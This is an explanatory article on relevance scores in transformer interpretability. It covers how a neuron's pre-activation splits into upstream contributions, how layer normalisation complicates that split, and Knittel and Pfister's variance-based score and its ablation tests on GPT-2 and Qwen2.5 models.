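# Relevance scores: measuring how much each transformer component contributes to a later activation

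## How a later activation splits into upstream terms

A relevance score estimates how strongly one part of a transformer influences a value computed later in the network. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. Relevance scores are used in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's weights and internal values to work out how it produces its outputs. For example, a researcher might want to know why a neuron activates on some texts but not others. Tens of thousands of earlier parts of the network could be responsible, and researchers can use relevance scores to rank them.

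Relevance scores rely on the fact that the input to a neuron is a sum, in which each earlier part of the network contributes its own term. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this decomposition in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, mostly for small models that have attention but no neurons. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) applied it to single neurons in the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families of language models, and ranked the terms by a score that combines the weights with the variance of activations.

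### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix supplies a vector for each token. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to.

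A layer consists of an attention block followed by a feedforward block (many papers call the feedforward block an MLP). *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the update for one layer as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{Feedforward}(\text{LN}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. In this arrangement, known as pre-normalisation, each block normalises its own copy of the stream and leaves the original unnormalised.

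The attention block moves information between token positions through several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current position, each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier positions. It multiplies the normalised stream at each of those positions by a value matrix and averages the resulting vectors using the attention weights. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream.

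The feedforward block works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a pre-activation by taking the dot product of its input weights with the normalised stream and adding a bias. A nonlinear function turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation. The simplest such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a similar but smoother function. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

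### The stream as a sum

Blocks change the residual stream only by adding to it, so at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is unusual among neural networks. Even ResNets, the image-recognition networks with the most similar design, apply nonlinear functions to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it.

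Each block's output is itself a sum. A feedforward block multiplies its list of neuron activations by a matrix, and a matrix times a list of numbers is the sum of the matrix's columns, each scaled by one of the numbers. The column that belongs to a neuron is its output vector, in the terms of Knittel and Pfister. They treat attention the same way. The averaged value vectors of all heads, laid end to end, form a list of numbers, and each entry in the list scales one column of the output matrix. They call such an entry an attention dimension, its value an attention activation, and the column its output vector. Embeddings and biases fit the same pattern if one gives them a constant activation of one. The residual stream at a given position is then

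$$x = \sum_s c_s v_s$$

where $s$ runs over all earlier components, $c_s$ is the activation of component $s$ on this input, and $v_s$ is its output vector. For neurons, attention dimensions and biases, training fixes the output vectors once and for all, and only the activations change from input to input.

### From the stream to the target

Let the target be a neuron in a later layer, with input weights $w$ and bias $b$. Between the stream and the neuron stands the normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write it as

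$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{Z} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad Z = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

$\mu$ is the mean of the $d$ numbers in the stream vector, and $Z$ (written $\sigma$ in the paper) is in effect their standard deviation. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The model multiplies by the learned vector $\gamma$ and then adds the learned vector $\beta$, both entry by entry.

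Three of these four operations cause no trouble. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can centre the stream by centring every output vector separately, that is, by subtracting from $v_s$ its own mean. Call the centred version $u_s$. The multiplication by $\gamma$ goes into the target's weights, which become $\tilde{w} = w \odot \gamma$. The addition of $\beta$ goes into its bias, which becomes $\tilde{b} = b + \langle w, \beta \rangle$. Only the division by $Z$ remains, and the target's pre-activation is

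$$z = \frac{\sum_s c_s \langle \tilde{w}, u_s \rangle}{Z} + \tilde{b}$$

The dot product $\langle \tilde{w}, u_s \rangle$ is the alignment between component $s$ and the target, and it depends only on the weights. The whole term $c_s \langle \tilde{w}, u_s \rangle / Z$ is the component's contribution on this input. A positive contribution pushes the neuron towards firing, and a negative one pushes it away from firing. A component contributes little if its activation is near zero or if its output vector is nearly perpendicular to the target's input weights.

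The alignment between two neurons is one entry in a matrix of what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. This matrix is the product of an earlier layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix, and it connects the two layers directly, however many layers lie between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product of activation and virtual weight for the edges of its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal features affect one another on a single prompt. Because each pair of endpoints has its own virtual weight, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* counts about 331 million of them for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

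The same derivation applies to other targets, because logits and the entries of an attention head's query, key and value vectors are also dot products with the normalised stream. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses this property of the query, key and value entries in its own decomposition.

### Why Z has to come from the actual run

The decomposition is exact, apart from rounding, even though $Z$ depends on the whole stream and therefore on every component. In a single run of the model on a given input, $Z$ has a definite value, and dividing a sum by a number is the same as dividing each term by it. The contributions and the bias therefore add up to the pre-activation that the model computed. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the step as treating the standard deviation as a constant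 instead of as a function of the input.

The split can mislead about what would have happened without a given component, because removing a component can change $Z$. Suppose the centred stream consists of two perpendicular terms whose entries have root-mean-square sizes 3 and 4, so $Z = \sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. Removing the larger term reduces $Z$ to 3, so the contribution of the smaller term grows by two thirds although its activation and alignment are the same as before. Similarly, doubling every term in the stream doubles $Z$ and leaves the pre-activation unchanged, whereas a linear function would double the part that comes from the stream.

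Baroni and colleagues measured how much this matters for the logits of GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They compared this change with direct logit attribution, which estimates the head's contribution with the original $Z$. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the measured effect. The difference was exactly zero in a version of GPT-2 Small in which they had replaced every $Z$ with a constant and retrained briefly. It was 58% in a control model with the same amount of retraining but ordinary normalisation, so retraining does not explain the improvement.

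Part of the gap has a consistent direction. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, which lowers $Z$ and enlarges everything that is left, partly making up for the loss. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, measured on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. The figure is rough because the compensation varies a lot between tokens and the calculation caps it between 0 and 100%. Both measurements are for whole heads. Removing a single neuron should shift $Z$ far less, though removing thousands together may shift it a lot.

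Some components influence the output almost entirely through $Z$, and a decomposition with a fixed $Z$ misses that influence. Baroni and colleagues studied three neurons in the last feedforward block of GPT-2 Medium that have large output vectors and raise or lower all logits by about the same amount. Replacing the activation of any of the three with its average worsened the model's predictions, even though an equal shift in every logit changes no probability. The predictions did not worsen when $Z was held constant. Other researchers had named these neurons confidence neurons because they regulate how much probability the model gives its top guess.

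$Z$ also differs between positions and layers. If the stream has grown between layer 3 and layer 10, the same activation and output vector contribute less to a target in layer 10 than to one in layer 3 with the same input weights. Elhage and colleagues say the main drawback of their treatment is that influences passing through different normalisations are hard to compare.

### How finely to cut

The equation holds for any way of splitting the stream into addends, and researchers choose different ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses whole layers and defines each one's contribution as the stream after it minus the stream before it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits attention blocks into heads and feedforward blocks into neurons. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits an attention block's output into one term for each input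 token that the information came from.

The number of terms depends on how finely the model is divided. For a neuron in the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, the upstream terms can be 23 block outputs or, more finely, 9,216 attention dimensions and 33,792 neurons, plus the embeddings and biases in either case. A coarse term's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the finer terms inside it, so if two neurons in the same block contribute 3 and −3, they cancel in the block's total.

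Neurons are a more natural unit than attention dimensions. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the division into neurons is part of the computation. The division of a head's averaged value vector into individual numbers is arbitrary by comparison. Rotating the value vectors inside a head and undoing the rotation in its output matrix would change the contributions of the attention dimensions, but not the head's total contribution or the model's behavior. Elhage and colleagues say that neuron activations, unlike value vectors, have a privileged basis.

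### RMSNorm and gated neurons

Most recent models differ from GPT-2 in a few details. They usually replace layer normalisation with RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the stream:

$$Z = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \epsilon}$$

The output vectors then enter the equation without centring, and the rest of the equation is unchanged. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses this form to write a model's logits as a sum of embedding, attention and feedforward outputs. Many recent models also encode position inside the attention blocks, using a method called rotary embedding. Positional information then reaches the stream only as part of attention outputs, so the sum has no separate term for it.

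A gated neuron computes two dot products with the normalised stream, applies the nonlinearity to one of them (the gate) and multiplies the result by the other. Each dot product splits into contributions as before, but the final product does not. When a gated neuron is the target, Knittel and Pfister explain only the gate in their layer-by-layer analysis. This leaves the other dot product unexplained, even though a neuron with an open gate writes nothing if that dot product is zero. When a gated neuron is an upstream component, they use the full product as its activation, because the product scales the output vector.

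### Direct and indirect effects

A component's contribution measures only its direct effect, the influence that reaches the target without passing through another component. Suppose an early neuron P has zero alignment with the target but strongly activates a neuron Q in the next layer, and Q has a large alignment with the target. P's contribution is zero, but switching P off would leave Q inactive and change the target. This is P's indirect effect, and the sum includes it in Q's contribution, through Q's activation.

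Whether an effect is direct depends on what counts as a component. Knittel and Pfister treat an attention dimension as a component with its own activation, so a neuron's influence that travels through an attention head to a later position is indirect. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the actual run, which makes each head a linear map. Their virtual weights include every route through heads, so the same influence counts as direct. They do not include routes through other neurons, because a neuron's nonlinearity does not split into a sum. Influence through $Z$ is also a borderline case. It passes through no other component, and Baroni and colleagues include it in the direct effect they measure, but a contribution at fixed $Z$ leaves it out.

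### A worked example with four inputs

In this invented example, the target is a ReLU neuron with a bias of −5, and $Z$ is 1 on every input to keep the arithmetic simple. Four components write to the stream: a neuron A, a token embedding B, and two attention dimensions C and D. The example uses four inputs with the same token at the target's position, so the embedding term is the same for all four.

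| Term | Alignment | Activation on inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Contribution on inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| Token embedding B | 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Attention dimension C | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Attention dimension D | 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Bias | | | −5, −5, −5, −5 |
| Pre-activation of the target | | | −2, −2, −2, 2 |

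The target fires only on input 4, with an activation of 2. On that input, A contributes 4, B contributes 3, C contributes 1 and D contributes −1. B has the largest alignment of the four and contributes the most on inputs 1 to 3, but it adds 3 on every input, so it doesn't account for the difference between input 4 and the others. Without B, however, the pre-activation on input 4 would be −1 and the target would never fire. C and D vary between inputs but cancel each other on every one.

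## A score built from alignment and variance

Each component makes a separate contribution for each input, so the four-input example gives four contributions per component. To rank the components by how much the target depends on them in general, each row has to be reduced to one number. Knittel and Pfister use the variance, so their score is high if a component's contribution changes a lot from input to input and zero if it is always the same. The average would put B first with 3, ahead of A with 1, even though B's contribution is the same for every input.

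### From contribution to score

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean. For component $s$ and target neuron $i$, the score is

$$R_{s \to i} = \text{Var}\left(\frac{c_s \langle \tilde{w}_i, u_s \rangle}{Z}\right) = \langle \tilde{w}_i, u_s \rangle^2 \; \text{Var}(\hat{c}_s), \qquad \hat{c}_s = \frac{c_s}{Z}$$

where $\hat{c}_s$ is the normalised activation. The second step works because the alignment is the same on every input. Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so the alignment moves outside the variance and becomes squared.

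In the example $Z$ is always 1, and the scores are as follows.

| Term | Squared alignment | Variance of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Token embedding B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention dimension C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention dimension D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's activations are 0, 0, 0 and 2, with a mean of 0.5. Three of the squared distances from that mean are 0.25 and one is 2.25, so their average is 0.75. The square root of a score gives the typical size of the change, in the same units as the pre-activation. It is about 1.7 for A and 1 for C and D.

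### One pass over sample data

The two factors can be computed separately. The alignments need no data, because one matrix product per pair of layers gives all of them. The variances need data, but they depend only on the component and the target's layer (through $Z$), so they are the same for every target neuron in that layer.

In GPT-2 Small, scoring about 807 million pairs of component and target neuron requires only 262,656 variances, along with the alignments. The model has 43,008 neurons and attention dimensions with at least one feedforward neuron downstream, and each has one variance for every feedforward block it can reach.

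A program can compute the variances while the model runs on the sample text, without storing any activations. It keeps running averages of $\hat{c}_s$ and $\hat{c}_s^2$, then subtracts the square of the first average from the second. *Everybody Prune Now* (2024) describes this method for a related score and recommends it for numerical stability over many batches. The subtraction can still lose precision when the mean is much larger than the spread, so the program should keep the averages in high precision. Knittel and Pfister took their statistics from part of MiniPile's training set, a small and varied text collection.

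### Why variance goes with mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a dataset. Replacing a single normalised activation $\hat{c}_s$ with its mean, while keeping every other term fixed, changes the target's pre-activation by the alignment times the distance of $\hat{c}_s$ from its mean. The average square of that change is exactly $R_{s \to i}$, so the score is the mean squared error that ablating this one term would cause. In their tests, Knittel and Pfister instead average $c_s$ before normalisation and divide by the actual $Z$ of each input, so the equality is exact there only if $Z$ is constant.

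Scores of this form were already in use for pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to delete whole input channels of a weight matrix without retraining. The researchers noticed that some channels in the LLaMA models hardly vary between samples, so a constant added to the layer's bias can replace them. To find these channels, they multiplied each channel's variance by the squared norm of its column of weights. The squared norm is the sum of the squared weights from that channel to each of the layer's outputs, so their score adds up the variances of the channel's contributions to all outputs. Knittel and Pfister's score keeps the outputs separate and also measures contributions between layers that are far apart.

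An and colleagues pruned half of LLaMA-7B and measured a perplexity of 31.8 on WikiText-2, against 12.6 for the intact model. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.) A competing method without retraining, adapted from the pruning method Wanda, reached 366. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the variance score, because their method also added the compensating bias and chose how much to remove from each layer. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) still uses the score, combined with the same kind of bias correction and a more varied set of sample texts.

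### Embeddings and gated neurons

The factorisation needs an output vector that stays fixed while its activation varies. An embedding's activation is always one and its vector depends on the token, so Knittel and Pfister score embeddings by alignment alone. This gives each token in the vocabulary its own score and shows which tokens push the target up or down. However, an alignment and a variance are not on the same scale, so the two kinds of score cannot be ranked together. In their ablation tests, Knittel and Pfister therefore always keep the token embedding and, in GPT-2, the position embedding, and rank only neurons and attention dimensions.

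One could also compute a variance for the token embedding by treating it as a single term whose alignment changes with the token. If half the tokens in a dataset had an alignment of 3 and the other half −1, and $Z$ were 1, the variance would be 4. This would put embeddings on the same scale as the other components, but the variance has to be calculated from the whole range of tokens and no longer splits into two factors.

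For an upstream gated neuron, the score needs the variance of the product of the activated gate and the other dot product, because the gate can stay constant while the neuron's output changes. Suppose the activated gate is 1 on every input while the other dot product alternates between 2 and −2. The gate has zero variance, but the product has a variance of 4. *HydraLLM* (2026) ranks parts of a model for removal by variance times squared outgoing weights. It uses the gate's variance, so it would give this neuron a score of zero.

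For a gated target, the score covers only the gate. Knittel and Pfister do not have a single score for the neuron's output, because the variance of a product depends on both factors jointly. When they ablate terms throughout a whole model, they also keep only the highest-scoring components as inputs to the other dot product.

### Terms that cancel or move together

The remaining difficulties follow from the formula and can be worked out on the invented example; they are deductions, not experimental results of Knittel and Pfister. The most serious concerns terms that vary together. The target's pre-activations are −2, −2, −2 and 2, which have a variance of 3. But the scores add up to 5. The variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of terms, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls:

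$$\text{Var}(z_i) = \sum_s R_{s \to i} + 2 \sum_{s<t} \text{Cov}(k_s, k_t)$$

Here $k_s$ is the contribution of component $s$. In the example, the covariance is 1 for A and C, −1 for A and D, and −1 for C and D. Twice their sum is −2, which accounts for the difference.

Because the score leaves out covariances, it can lead a researcher to keep the wrong terms. Suppose a researcher keeps A, B and D and mean-ablates C. C's average is zero, so the pre-activations become −1, −3, −1 and 1, each off by 1. If the researcher also mean-ablates D, all four return to their correct values, so keeping D made the result worse even though D has a fairly high score.

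Positively correlated terms cause the opposite error. If 100 terms make identical contributions, each with a variance of 0.01, then each scores 0.01 and ranks far below A. But their standard deviations of 0.1 add up to 10, so their sum has a variance of 100, and ablating all of them would do far more damage than ablating A.

Trained models contain terms that cancel. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an example in a one-layer transformer. The researchers replaced the feedforward block with a transcoder, a trained substitute whose units are meant to be easier to interpret, and studied a unit that fires on newline tokens. The unit receives information about the token's position both directly and through attention. These two inputs nearly cancel: a regression of one on the other had a slope of −0.993 and explained 91% of the variance. These figures imply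 that the variance of the inputs' sum is about 5% of the sum of their variances. A variance-based score would rank both inputs highly, although their sum is nearly constant.

Cancellation may be common between neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that whole layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The contributions of two such vectors to a target with randomly chosen input weights tend to have opposite signs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect almost disappeared when the two vectors came from different tokens. This suggests that the vectors covary, because two constant vectors that opposed each other would do so on any pair of tokens.

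Patrawala and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2 but not in GPT-2. If Qwen2.5 resembles Qwen2, covariance should be a larger problem in Qwen2.5 than in the GPT-2 models that Knittel and Pfister also studied. But Patrawala and colleagues measured layers, so their results are little evidence of how any particular pair of neurons covaries.

A standard way to divide the variance of a sum is to give each term its covariance with the total, so that the shares add up to the variance. In *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016) considered how much each asset in a portfolio adds to the variance of the total return. The amount depends on which assets are already in the portfolio, so they averaged it over every order in which the assets could be added. They proved that this average, the Shapley value, equals the covariance of the asset's return with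 the total return. In the example, the shares are 3 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and −1 for D, which add up to 3. D's share is negative because D is low on input 4, where the target is high.

These shares also do not depend on how finely one divides the stream. If C and D are merged into one term, its share is 0, which is the sum of their separate shares. Their variance-based scores are 1 each when separate, but the merged term's score is 0. This consistency helps with attention dimensions, because the way a head is divided into dimensions is arbitrary. But the shares are no better at predicting the effect of ablating a single term. Ablating D alone causes a mean squared error of 1, which equals its variance-based score, not its share.

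Covariance shares take more storage, though still only one pass over the data. Let $\hat{x}$ be the centred stream divided by $Z$. The target's pre-activation is $\langle \tilde{w}_i, \hat{x} \rangle$ plus a constant, so the share of component $s$ is

$$\langle \tilde{w}_i, u_s \rangle \, \langle \tilde{w}_i, \text{Cov}(\hat{c}_s, \hat{x}) \rangle$$

The covariance in this expression is a vector with one entry per dimension of the stream. For GPT-2 Small, it replaces each of the 262,656 variances with 768 numbers, or about 202 million in total. That is manageable for a small model, but the count grows quickly with model size.

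Knittel and Pfister claim that the sets of terms they select are sufficient to preserve a neuron's activation, not that they are the smallest such sets. They say that more expressive scores might find smaller ones. Leaving out covariance is therefore consistent with their claims, but it limits what one can conclude from a component's rank.

### Constant terms and rare ones

A constant term has zero variance however large it is. This suits the method, because mean ablation leaves a constant term unchanged. But it can mislead someone who reads the ranking as a full account of why a neuron fires. The target would never fire without B, and B's variance doesn't reflect that.

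A constant bias scores exactly zero only if $Z$ is constant too. Suppose a bias contributes 30 when $Z$ is 1, and $Z$ is 1 on half of the inputs and 1.25 on the rest. The contribution is then 30 on half of the inputs and 24 on the rest, so its variance is 9, three times A's score, even though the bias never changes.

A different problem is that rarely active components can score highly. A neuron with normalised activation $h$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and zero on the others, has a variance of $h^2 p(1-p)$. With an alignment of 1, a neuron that reaches 50 on one input in a thousand scores about 2.5, well above C and D, even though it contributes nothing on the other 999. The high score can be right, since a selective target may respond to just such a rare signal. For example, A is active on only one of the four inputs, and it makes the target fire there.

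But a sample may contain too few of these inputs. If it contains only inputs 1 to 3, A scores zero while C and D still score about 0.9. More generally, if a neuron fires on one token in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 independent tokens has a 37% chance of containing no firings. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, which usually makes a miss more likely. Even with ten firings in the sample, the estimated variance would typically be off by about 30%. More data reduces this error, but the rarest neurons may require a very large sample.

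The variance also counts changes that don't affect the target's output. If a term moves a ReLU neuron's pre-activation back and forth between −10 and −6, it scores 4, more than A, even though the neuron's output stays at zero.

### No sign and no particular prompt

Squaring the alignment removes its sign, so a component that excites the target can have the same score as one that suppresses it. For a ReLU neuron such as A, the sign of the alignment shows whether the neuron excites or suppresses the target, because its activation is never negative. An attention dimension such as C can be positive or negative. C raises the target on inputs 2 and 4 and lowers it on inputs 1 and 3, so the sign of its alignment is not enough to determine the direction of its effect. The missing sign doesn't matter for deciding which terms to keep, because removing a strong suppressor changes the target as much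 as removing a strong exciter.

The score also describes a whole dataset. A scores 3 even though it contributes nothing on inputs 1 to 3, so its score would not help a researcher explain why the target was inactive on input 1. Knittel and Pfister deliberately use one fixed set of components per target to show what the neuron depends on across many texts. They acknowledge that choosing components separately for each input might make the sets smaller. Using a different kind of dataset, such as computer code instead of news articles, would change the variances and could change the ranking, even though every alignment would stay the same.

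## Do the highest-scoring terms determine the activation?

Knittel and Pfister tested their scores by ablation. For each target neuron, they kept the highest-scoring terms, replaced every other term with its average, and compared the resulting pre-activation with the real one. Keeping at least 10% of the terms gave a close match in all five models. In most layers, keeping 5% was enough to tell fairly reliably when the neuron was active.

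### Keeping the top terms and averaging the rest

Knittel and Pfister call the altered value the patched pre-activation. For target neuron $i$, it is

$$\tilde{z}_i = \frac{\sum_{s \in K} c_s \langle \tilde{w}_i, u_s \rangle + \sum_{s \notin K} \bar{c}_s \langle \tilde{w}_i, u_s \rangle}{Z} + \tilde{b}_i$$

$K$ is the set of kept terms, including the embeddings, and $\bar{c}_s$ is the average activation of component $s$. $Z$ is the value from the unmodified run. Each target neuron has its own $K$, and a component missing from one neuron's set still contributes normally to other neurons.

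The four-input example shows how much the result depends on which inputs are kept and what values replace the rest. C and D both average zero, and B always contributes 3.

| Terms kept | Replacement for the other terms | Pre-activation on inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | −2, −2, −2, 2 |
| A and B | mean | −2, −2, −2, 2 |
| A, B and C | mean | −3, −1, −3, 3 |
| A | mean | −2, −2, −2, 2 |
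| A | zero | −5, −5, −5, −1 |

Keeping A and B reproduces the target exactly. Adding C without D makes the fit worse, because C and D cancel each other. Keeping only A also reproduces the target if the other terms are held at their means, because the mean of B supplies the required constant 3. If the other terms are set to zero instead, the target never fires.

Knittel and Pfister ran the test on every feedforward neuron in GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL, which have between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with gated neurons. They tested on MiniPile text that they had not used to compute the means and variances.

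They used two measures of fit. The first is the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely a neuron's patched and actual pre-activations follow a straight line across tokens. They averaged it over all neurons in a layer. The second is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen token on which the neuron is active has a higher patched pre-activation than a randomly chosen one on which it is inactive. They count a neuron as active when its activation is above 0.5. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

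Neither measure detects a constant error. In the last row of the table, every pre-activation is 3 too low and the target never fires, yet the correlation and the AUROC are both 1. This is a smaller problem with mean ablation, which keeps the average pre-activation about right. But both measures would also miss an error where the patched pre-activation rises and falls at the right times but by only half the right amount, which could make the neuron fire much less often than it should.

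### Results for single neurons

With only the highest-scoring 5% of terms kept, most layers had an AUROC above 0.9. Knittel and Pfister also tried keeping random terms in the middle layer of each model, and the AUROC was only about 0.7 to 0.86 even with 25% kept. The top-ranked terms therefore matter much more than average, though an AUROC of 0.9 is less impressive than it would be if random sets scored 0.5.

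If $Z$ is constant and the kept terms are uncorrelated with the ablated ones, the correlation equals the square root of the share of the pre-activation's variance that the kept terms supply. For a correlation of 0.9, the kept terms must then supply 81% of the variance, while a random quarter of many similar terms would give a correlation of about 0.5. Covariances between terms can raise or lower these figures.

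Even 5% or 10% of the terms can be too many for a person to read through. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has 43,008 upstream neurons and attention dimensions, so 5% is about 2,150 and 10% is about 4,300. In GPT-2 XL, 5% is nearly 19,000.

Only some of the kept neurons are active on any single input. Knittel and Pfister estimate that if a neuron depends on 10% of upstream neurons and about 5% of neurons are active, only about 0.5% of upstream neurons contribute meaningfully at once. That would be about 170 neurons for a target in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The estimate assumes that the kept neurons are active as rarely as the others, but the variance score tends to be higher for neurons that are active often, so the real number could be higher.

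One test, run on the middle layer of each model, kept only the strongest 15% or 5% of neuron activations in each earlier layer and set the rest to the average value of a neuron that is not firing. The AUROC hardly changed. Most of the useful information from upstream neurons therefore comes from those that are strongly active on the current input.

First-layer neurons are an exception, losing little accuracy even when the test keeps only 1% of the terms. In GPT-2 Small, the only terms upstream of these neurons besides the embeddings and biases are 768 attention dimensions, so 1% is about eight. Since the test always keeps the embeddings, the result suggests that the embeddings largely determine these neurons' activations. It provides little evidence that the score picks the right attention dimensions.

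Results also varied between layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where early and late layers did noticeably better than middle ones.

Other researchers have also found small sets of neurons that produce a model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's activations using a few features at a time. However, their circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) explain whole tasks, not the inputs to a single neuron.

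### Alignment matters more than variance

Knittel and Pfister also ranked terms by the size of their alignment alone and by variance alone, again in the middle layer of each model. Alignment alone did almost as well as the full score in GPT-2 Small, Large and XL. Adding the variance clearly helped in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, especially for small numbers of terms. Variance alone was much worse than the full score in every model.

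Variance alone cannot identify which components matter to a particular neuron. Knittel and Pfister suggest that including variance in the score helps most in models where some components vary much more than others. If all components varied equally, the full score and alignment would give the same ranking.

Alignment also has some predictive value in larger models. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. They changed the activation of one or two neurons that carried about half of the judgment, and measured how much this changed what 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to it. Contributions tended to change more for directions whose input weights were better aligned with the altered neurons, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But the researchers had chosen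 all 81 for writing words related to truth or falsity, so the result may not hold for components in general.

### Where the top terms come from

The selected terms come disproportionately from the layers just before the target. Knittel and Pfister kept 15% of the terms and counted how many components were selected from each earlier layer. In the GPT-2 models, components in the upper half of the network tended to influence a wider range of later layers, while lower layers had more local effects. Qwen2.5-0.5B relied more on attention dimensions, particularly in its early and middle layers.

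The selection included almost no components from the first attention block in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL or Qwen2.5-0.5B. Those blocks could still affect later neurons indirectly, but the score does not measure indirect effects.

The preference for nearby layers may partly come from terms that cancel each other, since these can score highly even when their sum changes little. This explanation is more plausible for Qwen2.5 than for the GPT-2 models, because Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers oppose each other in Qwen2.

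### Ablating in all layers at once

In the neuron-level test, all earlier components kept their original activations, so errors could not build up. Knittel and Pfister therefore ran a harder test in which they applied every neuron's mask in all feedforward blocks at once, so an error in one layer changed the inputs to later layers. They measured the effect on perplexity, again on held-out MiniPile text.

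Keeping 75% of the terms barely changed perplexity when the terms were chosen by score, but raised it noticeably when they were chosen at random. In another experiment, only the components with the highest variance were kept, which is similar to ordinary pruning because all neurons lose the same components.

Keeping a smaller share of the terms raises perplexity under any ranking. Knittel and Pfister therefore looked for the point where perplexity starts to rise faster and the full score no longer does better than variance alone.

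| Model | Share of terms kept where the advantage shrinks |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | between 10% and 5% |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | around 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | between 25% and 15% |

The larger GPT-2 models needed a larger share of their terms. They also have more layers in which errors can build up, so this does not show that their individual neurons depend on more inputs. The test was harder for Qwen2.5-0.5B because Knittel and Pfister masked the inputs to both dot products of each gated neuron.

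The full score selects a different set of components for each neuron, while variance alone selects one set for all neurons in a layer, so the comparison is not between equally small models. The full score's advantage is evidence that neurons depend on different inputs. It does not mean that one could delete 90% of the model's components, because a component left out for one neuron may be important to another.

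Knittel and Pfister list several limits. Their largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, and they did not test instruction-tuned models. They used the same collection of texts for both the statistics and the tests. The neuron-level test covers only direct contributions, and perplexity is an average that could hide damage to particular abilities.

### Mean, zero and optimal ablation

All these results depend on mean ablation, which replaces terms with their means and so removes only the variation around them. The main alternative, zero ablation, sets an activation to zero, which also removes the average contribution, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains.

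The choice of method may matter especially in GPT-2. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much the two methods reduced accuracy on grammar tests in several language models. The two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher in five model families, whose average activations were close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations were often far from zero.

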